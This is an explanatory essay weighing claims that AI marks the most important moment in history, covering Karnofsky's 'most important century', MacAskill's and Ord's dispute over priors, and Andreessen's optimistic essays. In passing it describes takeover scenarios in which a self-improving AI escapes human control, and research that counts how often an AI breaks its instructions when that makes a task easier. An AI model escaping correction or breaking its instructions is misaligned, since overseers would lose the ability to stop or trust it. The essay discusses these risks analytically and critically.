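# Techno-optimist essays that call AI the most important moment in history, and the case against them

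## What the essays claim and who disputes it

Since 2021, several people who build or fund artificial intelligence have published long essays arguing that AI is the most important development in human history. Most expect it to go well. Some are outright techno-optimists, who see technological progress as the main source of human welfare and want to speed it up, or at least not hold it back.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote an early example, the "most important century" series, on his blog Cold Takes. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Netscape and of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published "Why AI Will Save the World" in June 2023. That October he published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" on his firm's website, a16z. In it he wrote that more technology can solve any material problem, including those created by technology.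 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who run two of the leading AI laboratories, have each written several such essays. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta published one in August 2026.

The essayists want to reach governments as well as the public. According to Fortune (2023), Andreessen told the technology writer Ben Thompson that the world had become hysterical about AI and needed correcting. By September 2026, the newsletter writer Michael Parekh thought the laboratory heads' essays were shaping American policy (*AI: The AI Existential Risk Essays, US vs China*, 2026). Parekh compared fourteen voices, ten of them from outside China, and found that every American forecast fell within a decade. Twelve of the fourteen assumed that a small group of companies, officials or scientists would make the decisions.

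Most of these authors also stand to make money if readers believe them. On the day Andreessen's essay came out, Fortune (2023) pointed out that AI is core to many of the start-ups he invests in. Amodei has said he usually writes about risks instead of benefits partly because he doesn't want to look like a propagandist. The conflict of interest is real, but it doesn't settle much, because many people with no company to promote hold similar views about how far AI will go.

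### Three meanings of "most important"

"Most important" can mean at least three things, and the essays often slide between them.

"Most important" can mean the largest change in how people live. Altman seems to have meant something like this in his September 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age", which M.G. Siegler quotes. Altman wrote that humanity has learned to turn sand into computer chips that run systems capable of creating ever more capable AI, and that this might prove "the most consequential fact about all of history so far". Andreessen compared AI to electricity and microchips.

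"Most important" can also mean the time when people's choices have the most influence on the long future, which is how Karnofsky uses it. He wrote that people alive this century could affect huge numbers of people to come, and that he did not "just mean that significant events are going to occur". His reason, given in *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*, was that whoever or whatever takes over from present-day humans might build very stable civilisations that have "locked in" values and could fill the galaxy for billions of years. Only people who act before that happens can shape it.

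The philosopher William MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, found talk of the most "important" time too vague to assess and offered a definition. A time is more influential the more expected good a person can do by spending a given amount of resources directly at that time, instead of investing it for later. Expected good is the good of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability. MacAskill gave the hypothetical example of a hunter-gatherer who had the chance to shape the entire human future but no way of knowing it, and who therefore would not have been influential even though the moment was pivotal. Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replied that the line between spending and investing is blurry, because persuading people to adopt better values seems to count as spending in one part of MacAskill's argument and as investing in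 another. Mogensen worked with a looser idea, that an era is uniquely important for how well the rest of human history goes.

Finally, the essays differ on whether AI will be good as well as important. Andreessen called it "quite possibly the most important – and best – thing our civilization has ever created", while Karnofsky, in the introduction to *The Most Important Century*, thought it "very unclear whether this would be a good or bad thing".

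A century can be important in one sense and not in others, as one of Karnofsky's asides shows. He suggested that the most important century for chimpanzees may have been one in which humans began to emerge. The emergence of humans changed chimpanzees' prospects enormously, but no chimpanzee had any say in it, and it is hard to argue that it went well for them.

If AI will transform medicine in the same way whatever anyone decides, the change is large but people have little influence over it. Amodei took roughly this view of AI's benefits in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He thought market forces would bring many of them about unless the risks "derail everything", whereas human action could greatly change how likely the risks were. So even in this very hopeful account, people can make the most difference by preventing harm.

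### Good and Kurzweil

The core argument is about sixty years old. I. J. Good was a mathematician who broke codes under Alan Turing during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and held that human survival depended on building the first such machine early. It would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, a critical history that shares its title with Amodei's essay, Good had guessed three years earlier that a computer able to design a better computer would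 probably arrive by 1978 and cost about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. The date was badly wrong, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a mass audience in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*. His "law of accelerating returns" holds that people use each generation of tools to build the next, so progress compounds. Any single technology eventually levels off, but a new one replaces it and improves faster. Kurzweil expected AI to match humans at everything by 2029 and people to merge with their machines around 2045, which he called the Singularity. The publisher's summary of a later Kurzweil book gives much the same timetable. Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil had used, objected that the curve might not rise forever and could be the middle of an S-curve, which rises steeply and then flattens. But fitting a curve to past data isn't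 enough to show where it will flatten. Fisher and Severini (2025) note in *Making AI Inevitable* that Modis once fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to settle at about 72%. In the United States it is now around 92%.

### The chain of claims

Most of the recent essays depend on some version of this chain:

1. AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI. This is recursive self-improvement: each generation of AI speeds up the making of the next.
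2. That process will quickly produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task.
3. Superintelligence will quickly transform the world, whereas electricity and the internet took decades to do so.
4. The result will be good.

Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, set out all of these claims except that the result will be good. He called this view the "superintelligence perspective" and wrote that, if true, it is "perhaps the most important truth in the history of humanity".

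In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman gave an optimistic version of the self-improvement claim. He wrote that people already use AI to do AI research faster, and called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", though it is not yet an AI rewriting its own code without help. He argued that progress would look very different if researchers could do ten years' work in a year, or in a month.

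Amodei asked what would happen in the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrived, setting aside how and when it would arrive. He defined powerful AI as a system that beats Nobel Prize winners in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies.

Each claim can be true while the next one is false. Take the search for a cancer cure.

Suppose AI takes over all the research at a company that builds AI, where half of a typical project is spent thinking and writing code and the other half waiting for computers to finish an experiment. Even an AI that thought instantly would only halve the project's length. The company would improve its models about twice as fast. Cancer researchers would get a better assistant, but they might wait a long time for one far beyond the best human scientist.

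Even if superintelligence arrived and designed a promising drug in an afternoon, doctors would still have to give it to patients and wait to see who survived. Amodei himself wrote that cells and animals run at a fixed speed, so a project like a cancer cure may have a minimum length that more intelligence can't reduce. He rejected the idea that a superior intelligence would transform the world in seconds or days, but found it just as implausible that it would add very little. He thought it would find ways around many of the obstacles over time.

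Finally, suppose the AI does find ways around them and new treatments arrive every week. People who understand biology that well can also make new diseases. The company that owns the AI could use its position to dominate everyone else, or the AI could pursue some goal of its own that has nothing to do with patients. Alignment aims to prevent that last outcome by making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers and users intend, so it does not stop a developer with bad intentions.

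Doubts compound along a chain of claims like this. Someone who gives each claim a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four together only about 24% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The 70% is arbitrary, and the chain isn't the only route to a good future with AI. People could build superintelligence without much help from AI, and slower, weaker AI could still do a lot of good. But an author who is confident in all four claims together needs to be very confident in each one.

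### Sceptics and safety researchers

Two groups of critics attack the chain, and they have little in common.

Sceptics deny that self-improvement, superintelligence and transformation will come as fast, or go as far, as the essays predict. A few deny that they can happen at all. The philosopher John Searle, for example, argued decades ago that a machine could not be genuinely intelligent. Most current sceptics make a more modest case. Williams sympathises with them but doubts that they have a conclusive argument, and insists that a responsible sceptic has to accept how quickly AI is improving.

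Many of the arguments for a modest effect come from economics. Fisher and Severini cite an estimate that research productivity halves roughly every 13 years because the easy discoveries are made first. At that rate, the world must double its research effort every 13 years to keep progress steady. If AI doubled the world's effective research effort every year, it would far outpace this decline, but a modest boost might do little more than offset it.

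Another argument is about bottlenecks, the steps in a process that nobody can speed up. Slow innovation in one part of the economy holds back every part that relies on it.

The economist Daron Acemoglu doubts that AI will do as well where success is hard to measure, as in management or design. There an AI has to learn by copying people, and Acemoglu expects that it won't surpass them. Williams reports that in November 2026 a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. This doesn't refute Acemoglu, because a computer can check a proof, which makes mathematics one of the areas where success is easy to measure.

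Safety researchers accept the forecasts that the sceptics reject, and some of them expect even faster change than the optimists do. In the view MacAskill associates with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI improves its own intelligence, perhaps overtaking the whole of humanity combined within days or weeks. It can then do as it likes with the human species, unless people have managed to control it and align it with human values. These researchers deny that the result will be good if AI development continues as it is, but they don't say that a good result is impossible. Bostrom thought that both "extremely good outcomes" and human extinction had a significant chance.

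If AI starts doing months of research in a day, that would be evidence against the sceptics but not against the safety researchers, who expected it. Optimists who answer the safety researchers with a list of impressive new abilities don't address their concern, and may even make them more worried. To be reassured, the safety researchers would need evidence that people can control such systems.

Fisher and Severini complain that public debate tends to jump to whether AI will help or harm humanity before asking whether it will transform society at all. In 2023, for instance, prominent researchers signed a statement that AI could cause human extinction, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, responded by calling for global governance of AI. Guterres treated the warning as the experts' verdict, but Fisher and Severini point out that experts were deeply divided over whether such powerful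 AI was coming.

The optimists and the safety researchers also overlap more than the titles of the essays suggest. In Parekh's comparison, nearly all the American laboratory leaders say the main risk is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop the AI systems they have built. Two exceptions are Zuckerberg, who worries more about concentrated power, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks the stories of doom are themselves the harm.

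Amodei is the clearest example of a writer who holds both the hopes and the fears. He wrote that most people underestimate both how good AI could be and how bad the risks could be, and that he concentrates on the risks because they are all that stands in the way of "a fundamentally positive future". He presented *Machines of Loving Grace* as a picture of the world "if everything goes right". In it he writes that an aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people to speed things up, but that with an unaligned AI "we're back to talking about risks". *Machines of Loving Grace*, the most detailed of the hopeful essays, therefore assumes that AI will be aligned, which the safety researchers doubt.

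## Karnofsky's "Most Important Century" and the objection that such a time is improbable

Holden Karnofsky, who isn't a techno-optimist, made the fullest argument that the present is a uniquely important time in his 2021 "most important century" series. In its opening essay, *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, he wrote that he was "not advocating excitement or glee" at the prospect of people or their machines spreading through the galaxy. Elsewhere on his blog, Cold Takes, he wrote that the thought of founding a billion-dollar company calls for a cheer, but the thought of living in the most important century made him "somewhat want to vomit". He ended with a call to vigilance instead of a call to action, because it is hard to tell which actions would help and which would harm.

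Karnofsky has ties to the AI industry. In the series, he thanks his wife, Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, and names her brother Dario among the people who most influenced its ideas. By August 2025 he worked at Anthropic, according to notes on the podcast episode *The most important century (with Holden Karnofsky)* (2025).

### Growth that can't last

A good part of the argument is about economic growth, not AI. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for only about two hundred years, though people think of this as normal because it has been true for as long as anyone alive can remember. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky used compound interest to show that growth this fast has to end.

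If the world economy kept growing by 2% a year, doubling about every 35 years, then after 8,200 years it would be 1.02^8200, or about 3 × 10^70, times its present size. Karnofsky estimated that the galaxy has about 5 × 10^69 atoms by dividing a high figure for the Milky Way's mass by the mass of a hydrogen atom, the lightest kind. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies the size of today's world economy. Most of those atoms would be out of reach anyway, since light crosses only a small part of the galaxy in 8,200 years. Karnofsky also cites a calculation that if energy use grows by 2.3% a year, people will need the output of every star in the galaxy within about 2,500 years.

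Some readers objected that wealth could keep growing without using more material, because people might keep inventing experiences they value more. Karnofsky answered with a deliberately absurd example in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. He supposed that the best second of a person's life was worth as much as everything the world produces in a year, that every second of a year was that good, and that every atom in the galaxy was a person having such a year. At 2% growth, the economy would reach that level in 9,150 years. Another 1,200 years of growth would require each of those lives to become 20 billion times better still. Karnofsky counted ten times too many seconds in a year, but correcting this would shorten the first figure by only about 116 years. He said that he wasn't offering a mathematical proof, and asked why anyone would expect a trend a couple of centuries old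 to last for another hundred centuries.

The calculation is correct, and it implies that the economy can grow at this century's rate for at most about 82 more centuries, unless it shrinks in between. That puts this century among the 80 or so fastest-growing there will ever be. This alone doesn't make the century decisive, because growth could slow gradually over thousands of years without any great turning point.

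Karnofsky sees three ways the present growth rate could end: growth could slow to nothing, a catastrophe could wreck civilisation, or growth could speed up until it hits the limits. An economy that doubled every year would reach the limits within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month would reach them within 20. He calls the third case explosion, and it is the only one in which most of the growth that will ever happen would fit into a single lifetime.

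### How AI could speed it up

Karnofsky takes the possibility of explosive growth seriously because growth has sped up over most of recorded history. He explains this with a feedback loop in which more food fed more people, more people had more ideas, and the ideas produced more food. In his illustration, eight people have one idea each, and each idea increases the food supply by half. Eight units of food become 8 × 1.5^8, or about 205, which feeds 205 people who then have 205 ideas.

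The feedback loop between wealth and population broke a couple of centuries ago, when extra wealth started to make people richer instead of more numerous. AI could restore the loop if it could do essentially all the human work in research. Karnofsky calls such systems PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". An economy with PASTA could turn its wealth into more researchers by building more computers. In standard models of economic growth, growth becomes explosive when research is fully automated, though it matters a great deal how complete the automation has to be. Karnofsky admitted in *The Most Important Century* that he could have said more about that, and about how AI would lock in the long-run future.

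In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky gave AI of roughly this kind a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. If it came, he saw at least an even chance that humans as we know them would soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happened, he saw at least an even chance that whatever replaced them could build a lasting civilisation across the galaxy. Multiplying these gives about 33% for the end of human dominance and about 17% for successors that could also build such a civilisation. Karnofsky put the odds that no other century matters more at 15–30%, depending on which of the two outcomes is meant.

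Karnofsky also has a fallback argument for readers who think AI will take much longer. Even if people need another 100,000 years before they can settle the galaxy, he points out, that delay would be less than one pixel wide on a chart of the galaxy's whole history. People alive today would still be among the very first of an enormous number. He thinks it more likely than not that some obstacle will prevent such an expansion altogether, but he can't see how anyone could be nearly certain of it. The fallback only supports the claim that this is an unusual era. If the era lasts 100,000 years, there's no particular reason to think the 21st century is the most important part of it.

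### MacAskill's objection

Karnofsky says he resisted his own conclusion for years because it sounded too much like a delusion of grandeur. William MacAskill turned that suspicion into an argument in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019). He asked how likely it is, before looking at any evidence, that a person can do more good for the long-run future in this century than in any other, past or future.

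MacAskill took a trillion years as the outer limit, roughly when the last stars will form, and gave civilisation a 0.01% chance of surviving that long. That gives an expected future of a million centuries. If one of them is the most influential and we have no reason to favour ours, the chance that it is ours is one in a million. MacAskill thought the final centuries were poor candidates because few people would be left to influence, but even when he spread the chance over only the first tenth of history, he got 1 in 100,000. In his later paper, he counted people instead of centuries. If 100 trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million, about the same as winning a lottery.

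A starting probability like this is called a prior. Evidence can raise it, and the Bayes factor measures by how much. It is the number of times likelier you would be to see the evidence if the claim were true than if it were false. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × Bayes factor

MacAskill assumed that people living at the most influential time would certainly see signs of it. He then asked how often people at other times would have seen equally convincing signs. He guessed 1%, or one century in the last hundred, and thought this was generous to his opponents. The first Christians could have made a good case for their own time, and so could people who lived through the Reformation or the world wars. In ancient China, Li Si urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the neighbouring lords, saying this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

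On these assumptions the Bayes factor is 1 divided by 0.01, or 100. That raises a starting probability of 1 in 100,000 to only about 1 in 1,000, even though statisticians regard a factor of 100 as decisive. Reaching 10% would take a factor of about 10,000, or about 10 million starting from the later paper's 1 in 100 million. A good randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance has a Bayes factor of about 3, and MacAskill couldn't see why informal arguments about future technology should count for much more than that.

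He thought the claim was "fishy" as well as unlikely. Any particular order of a shuffled deck of cards is extremely improbable, yet you believe it when you see it. But if the cards come out in perfect order, you suspect that nobody shuffled them. Similarly, people who conclude that they live at the most influential time ever should first suspect their own reasoning. They notice events around them more than distant ones, and those who want action against extinction have a motive to think the risk is high.

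MacAskill accepted that the present is unusual in several ways, such as its fast growth and its early place in history. These raised his own estimate above one in a million, to somewhere between 0.1% and 1%. He called the range "very made-up and very unstable".

### Ord, Karnofsky and Mogensen on the prior

Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, a book about the risk of human extinction, replied in the comments under MacAskill's 2019 post. He agreed that the evidence couldn't overcome a prior as low as MacAskill's, but thought the prior was wrong.

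Some events can happen only once, such as human extinction or one group fixing its values in place forever. Early centuries are therefore more likely to contain such an event than late ones, which may never come or may come after it has already happened. Ord used Laplace's rule of succession to roughly estimate the chance. Under this rule, if you begin with no idea how likely an event is, and it fails to happen in n periods, its chance of happening in the next period is 1/(n + 2). Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for this century is about 1 in 2,000. Ord preferred to count people rather than centuries, because people cause these events. By his estimate, about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, which puts the chance at about 1 in 20. A slightly different version of the rule halves both figures.

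MacAskill thought Ord was answering a different question. Ord had estimated the chance that a pivotal event happens this century, but MacAskill wanted the chance that we are the most influential people, and he thought Laplace's rule gives silly answers to questions of that kind. Under the rule, the first human being would have had to give a 50% chance to being the strongest person who would ever live, even if billions more were coming. Ord replied that he wouldn't use the rule for something like strength if the total number of people were known. He would use it only if nobody had any idea how many people were still to come, or if the event could happen only once. He also objected that MacAskill's method would let people conclude that they are safe from extinction just by assuming that they have a long future. A century that ended in extinction would unsurprisingly be one of the most influential,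 so a tiny prior for influence implies a tiny chance of extinction this century.

Ord's argument seems stronger, at least for events that can't be repeated. MacAskill granted that early generations deserve extra weight, though he thought Ord gave them far too much. Neither method fits the past well. Spreading the probability evenly over a billion years would have made it very unlikely for people to reach the Moon within their first million. A rule like Ord's would have put the expected date much earlier than the actual one.

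Karnofsky got to a number between the two. He supposed that people will probably launch a galaxy-wide civilisation at some point in the next 1,000 centuries, which gives each century about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one that matters. He admitted that this is still about a hundred times lower than his own estimate, so the rest has to come from evidence about this century in particular. Part of that evidence is how young AI research is. Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky then helped to run, estimated an 8% chance of general AI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100, based only on the length and scale of the effort so far and the fact that it hadn't yet succeeded. Because people only began trying in 1956, the next few decades will be a large share of all the work ever done, which they wouldn't be if people had been trying for thousands of years.

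The table applies the same evidence to each of these priors.

| Prior | Source | After a Bayes factor of 3 | After a Bayes factor of 100 | Factor needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | MacAskill, counting people | 1 in 33 million | 1 in 1 million | 11 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | MacAskill, counting centuries | 1 in 33,000 | 0.1% | 11,000 |
| 1 in 2,000 | Ord, counting centuries | 0.15% | 4.8% | 222 |
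| 1 in 1,000 | Karnofsky | 0.3% | 9.1% | 111 |
| 1 in 20 | Ord, counting people | 14% | 84% | 2 |

Even when everyone agrees on the evidence, the answer ranges from one in a million to 84%. As MacAskill complained, the rows don't all measure quite the same claim, which is part of the difficulty. Someone who can't decide between the rows and gives Ord's 1 in 20 even modest weight ends up with a substantial probability.

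Andreas Mogensen objected to how MacAskill framed the hypothesis. Mogensen says the usual version is that humanity faces unprecedented risks and will survive to fulfil its potential only if it responds wisely. MacAskill's version says that we are among the most influential people "out of a truly astronomical number of people who will ever live". This makes a vast future part of the claim, which is why the prior is so small.

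Suppose there is a 10% chance that civilisation lasts for only 200 centuries and a 90% chance that it lasts for 10 million. A randomly chosen century has a 1 in 200 chance of being the most influential in the short history, and almost no chance in the long one. Weighted by the probability of each history, the chance is about 1 in 2,000. Dividing 1 by the average length instead gives about 1 in 9 million, which is wrong because the long history dominates that average. MacAskill answered, in a March 2020 addition to his post, that he meant only the case in which the future is enormous, since that is what people who talk about the hinge of history are hoping for. This restriction keeps the prior low, but it also means that the low prior is no argument against a high risk of extinction this century, because extinction would rule out an enormous future.

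### DeBoer's "temporal Copernican principle"

The writer Freddie deBoer popularized a simpler version of the objection in 2024. Copernicus argued that the Earth is not the centre of the universe, and scientists have since been wary of theories that put humans in a special place. *The Temporal Copernican Principle* applies the same caution to time. DeBoer's main target was the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who tells readers that AI is about to change humanity. DeBoer supposed that humans will exist for a total of about 300,000 years and that Harari will live for 100 of them. He asked how likely the most important period in history was to fall within that lifetime, and called the belief that it does an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence.

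DeBoer put the lifetime at 0.33% of human history. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom deBoer had also criticised, noticed that the right figure is 0.033%, or 1 in 3,000, which strengthens deBoer's case. In *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, Alexander (2024) still disagreed with him, because years are not interchangeable. Humanity probably came closest to destroying itself in 1983, within deBoer's own lifetime, when a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false. The timing is unsurprising, since nobody could have started a nuclear war in the Stone Age, but deBoer's reasoning would make it an astonishing coincidence.

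Alexander is right about this. New technology comes from people who already have a lot of technology, and both the people and the technology are heavily concentrated in the last few centuries. DeBoer's prior is also much higher than MacAskill's, because he gives humanity only another 50,000 years. Evidence with a Bayes factor of 100 would raise a probability of 1 in 3,000 to about 3%, which most people would consider high for something that could end human control of the world. Three years earlier, Karnofsky had made the related point that somebody will presumably live in the most important century, and that a rule that would reliably make those people deny it is a bad rule.

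### Which objections survive

Arguments from priors, such as that ours is only one century among many, are weak against the claim that AI will bring the largest change ever in how people live. The economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all of earlier history, so a record-breaking change soon would fit the long-run pattern. Whether one is coming depends on what AI can do.

The claim that people alive now have more influence over the long future than anyone else is harder to defend. MacAskill's point about false alarms holds for any prior, because it concerns the strength of the evidence. He guessed that one in a hundred past centuries would have offered equally convincing signs. If the true figure were one in two, the Bayes factor would be only 2, and even Ord's 5% prior would rise to just under 10%. To answer this objection, Karnofsky's side needs evidence that Li Si could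 not have had, such as measurements of machines doing research.

MacAskill's second argument, which doesn't use a prior, is that people's influence has grown over time because their knowledge has grown. A well-educated European in 1600 who wanted to help the distant future would have done best to pass their money on to us, since nobody then knew what the main risks were. We may be just as ignorant compared with people in 2200. Money that earns 5% a year grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so MacAskill thinks altruists should generally invest instead of spending now.

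That is good advice only if the decision can wait. If AI settles this century which values will last, savings meant for 2200 will arrive too late. MacAskill would answer that the decisive moment could just as well come in the next few centuries as in this one. Karnofsky can't rule that out, because by his own figures there is about a one in three chance that the necessary AI doesn't arrive by 2100. Even if it does arrive, a later revolution could matter more, just as the computer followed the steam engine.

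Karnofsky doesn't insist that this century is the most important ever. He wrote on Cold Takes that if something even more remarkable happens five billion years from now, he would still think the general idea of the series was "importantly right". The weaker claim is that AI could soon settle things that later generations can't undo. MacAskill's priors count much less against this claim, because several centuries could each be dangerous without any being the most influential of all time.

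## Andreessen's "Why AI Will Save the World" and "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto"

Karnofsky wasn't sure whether powerful AI would be good or bad, but Marc Andreessen is sure it will be good. In "Why AI Will Save the World", published on the a16z website, he wrote that we have a moral obligation to develop AI and spread it widely. Four months later, in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", he called preventing AI that would have saved lives "a form of murder".

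### The argument from intelligence

Andreessen began with research on human intelligence. He wrote that smarter people do better at almost everything, including school, work, health and parenting. He also credited intelligence with giving humanity science, medicine and industry, without which, he said, we would all still live in mud huts. He argued that because AI can add to human intelligence, it can improve nearly everything that intelligence improves.

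The conclusion may be right, but it doesn't follow from the research. Studies of this kind compare people with one another, and some of what the smarter ones gain comes at other people's expense. If everyone became smarter, there would be no more top jobs than before. Also, people mostly use their intelligence for their own ends, which can harm others, so an AI's intelligence helps you only if the AI and whoever runs it are working for you.

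The historical half of the argument is stronger, though Andreessen exaggerated it. He put the rise in living standards at about 10,000-fold over 4,000 years. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, estimated that Americans live about 50 times better than people in the poorest countries, who don't live much better than most people in history did. Average consumption in the United States is about $40,000 a year. If that were 10,000 times the ancient level, people in the ancient world would have lived on $4 a year. But a 50-fold rise is still enormous, and it is enough for Andreessen's argument.

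### Society, jobs, inequality and misuse

Andreessen then answered five common fears: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, make inequality much worse, or help bad people do bad things. He agreed only with the last one.

When Andreessen wrote about AI ruining society, he meant hate speech and misinformation, and he thought restricting them would do more harm than they would. He had concluded from his experience with social media that once a system exists for restricting even terrible content, governments and activists keep demanding more restrictions. He thought the fight over AI would matter far more, because AI would probably become "the control layer for everything in the world". That prediction is a good reason to worry about who sets the rules, but it is hard to reconcile with his statement in the same essay that AI is a computer program like any other.

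Andreessen answered fears of job loss with the standard economic argument. When machines make goods more cheaply, prices fall, people spend the savings on other things, and new industries hire the workers who lost their jobs. Employers also pay more to workers whom technology has made more productive, since a rival would otherwise hire them away. Andreessen applied this argument even to AI that replaces all existing human labour. Entrepreneurs would create new industries and hire people to work in them, and would do so again if AI took over those jobs too.

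But the cycle creates jobs only if people can do some of the new work as cheaply as AI can. In the manifesto, Andreessen appealed to comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by buying most things from others. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary should still hire one, because typing takes time away from surgery. This argument depends on the surgeon's hours being limited. If a company can keep adding copies of an AI that does a secretary's work for ten cents an hour, no employer will pay a human secretary much more than that. Comparative advantage means the secretary will still have something to sell, but it doesn't guarantee a wage that covers rent. Andreessen could reply that prices will collapse too, so ten cents will buy a great deal. That may be true of software or legal advice, but it is less likely for land.

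Andreessen responds to concerns about inequality by arguing that the owners of a technology get richest by selling it to everyone. His example is Tesla, which used the money from an expensive sports car to develop cheaper cars. In the manifesto he adds an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its value. This is a good argument that most people will get to use AI, but a weaker one that wealth won't become more concentrated, since by Andreessen's own account selling cars to the mass market made Elon Musk the richest man in the world.

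Andreessen agreed that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. He thought a ban was hopeless, because AI is only mathematics and code, and anyone can learn to build it from free courses. He wanted the authorities to enforce existing laws and use AI for defence, and pointed out that nearly every harmful use of AI is already a crime, including making a bioweapon. But prosecutors can act before an attack only if someone discovers the plot, and a law does little to deter an attacker who expects to die. His argument therefore depends mostly on defence, and he gave no reason to expect that defenders will always keep up. He thought the greatest risk was that China would dominate AI, and his remedy was for the West to build it as fast as possible.

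### "AI doesn't want"

In "Why AI Will Save the World", Andreessen called the fear that AI will wipe out humanity a category error. He argued that evolution made animals fight to survive, while AI is code that people build, own and control. "AI doesn't want, it doesn't have goals", he wrote, and it is no more likely to come alive than a toaster.

Safety researchers' argument that AI could cause harm assumes only goal-directed behaviour, meaning that a system picks actions that lead to some result and finds ways around obstacles. The system doesn't have to be alive or want anything in the way people do. A chess program has no feelings about winning, but it will take your undefended queen. The harm doesn't have to be intended either, and critics of the essay pointed out that nobody who built the Chernobyl power station wanted it to melt down.

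Andreessen's comparison of AI to a toaster also fits less well now than when he made it. On Joe Rogan's podcast in May 2026, he and Rogan discussed AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. An agent that keeps changing a piece of software until it works has a goal in the only sense that matters here.

Andreessen could fairly answer that having a goal is very different from having one that leads to disaster. The chess program only plays chess, and its owner can switch it off. The safety researchers' argument about loss of control is mainly about whether people could still switch off a far more capable system. Andreessen also asked what would falsify their hypothesis and how anyone would know that the danger was close. Those are good questions, because a theory that predicted doom whatever happened would be useless. Researchers can test parts of the theory,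 for instance by giving an AI system a task that is easier to finish by breaking its instructions and counting how often it breaks them. Andreessen didn't say what result would change his own mind.

His praise of intelligence also makes the fear of AI more reasonable. In the manifesto he wrote, "We are the apex predator; the lightning works for us." If intelligence rather than strength put humans in that position, they have some reason to be careful about building something much more intelligent than they are.

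### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen attributed the widespread worry about AI to a moral panic, like the ones that greeted electric lighting, cars and radio. He divided its leaders into "Baptists" and "bootleggers", a distinction that economists take from the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban because they sincerely thought drink was harmful, while bootleggers liked it because they sold illegal alcohol.

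Andreessen divided the people who call for AI regulation into "Baptists", who sincerely fear the technology, and "bootleggers", who hope that regulation will protect them from competitors. He expected the bootleggers to win. His example was the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which reformers wanted in order to break up the "too big to fail" banks, but those banks are now much larger. He also counted many safety researchers as bootleggers, since universities and activist groups pay them to warn about AI, and he compared the movement to an apocalyptic cult. He suspected AI developers who warn about their own work of boasting.

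Andreessen's warning about regulation deserves to be taken seriously, because large companies can afford compliance costs that would put a small one out of business. But it is very weak evidence about whether AI is dangerous, since people can earn a living from studying a real danger, as cancer researchers do. Andreessen also has a stake in light regulation, as an investor in AI companies. To his credit, he admitted that questioning people's motives isn't enough, and that a moral panic can grow out of a legitimate concern.

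Andreessen's history of panics is selective. He took it from Pessimists Archive, a project that collects old fears about new technology, and those fears tend to look silly now. A collection of early warnings about asbestos and leaded petrol would give the opposite impression.

### Technology's record

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) widened the argument from AI to technology in general. He argued that technology is the only source of growth that can last forever, because populations are levelling off and natural resources are limited. He listed problems that it has already solved, such as starvation, darkness and pandemics. He named "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the labels for a six-decade campaign against technology. His enemies included the Precautionary Principle, roughly the rule that people should hold back a new technology until they know it is safe.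 He blamed it for the failure to build more nuclear power stations.

According to Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023), Andreessen had influence with Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and was due to be a star guest at Schumer's next forum on AI. A writer at 404 Media complained that Andreessen was attacking a straw man in the manifesto, since most reasonable people like technology in general.

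A more sympathetic group of critics, who call their position techno-humanism, think Andreessen is right about nearly all of human history. They agree that people still underrate what technology and free markets have done, but point out that technology has also made the worst disasters bigger. Armies got the machine gun and then the nuclear bomb, factory farming became possible, and a small group may soon be able to engineer a pandemic. The critics could remain techno-optimists if those were the only problems, because growing wealth has made wars rarer and cheap meat substitutes might end factory farming.

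Techno-humanists disagree with Andreessen about technology that makes decisions. Until now people have decided how to use each new invention, and free people with better tools have generally moved the world towards what people value. AI systems that take over those decisions will move it towards whatever the systems aim for. Techno-humanists think this will most likely go well, but they want a much better scientific understanding of AI systems' motives and human values before people hand over much power. They see little to gain from rushing, since humanity has plenty of time and can't start again if it loses control.

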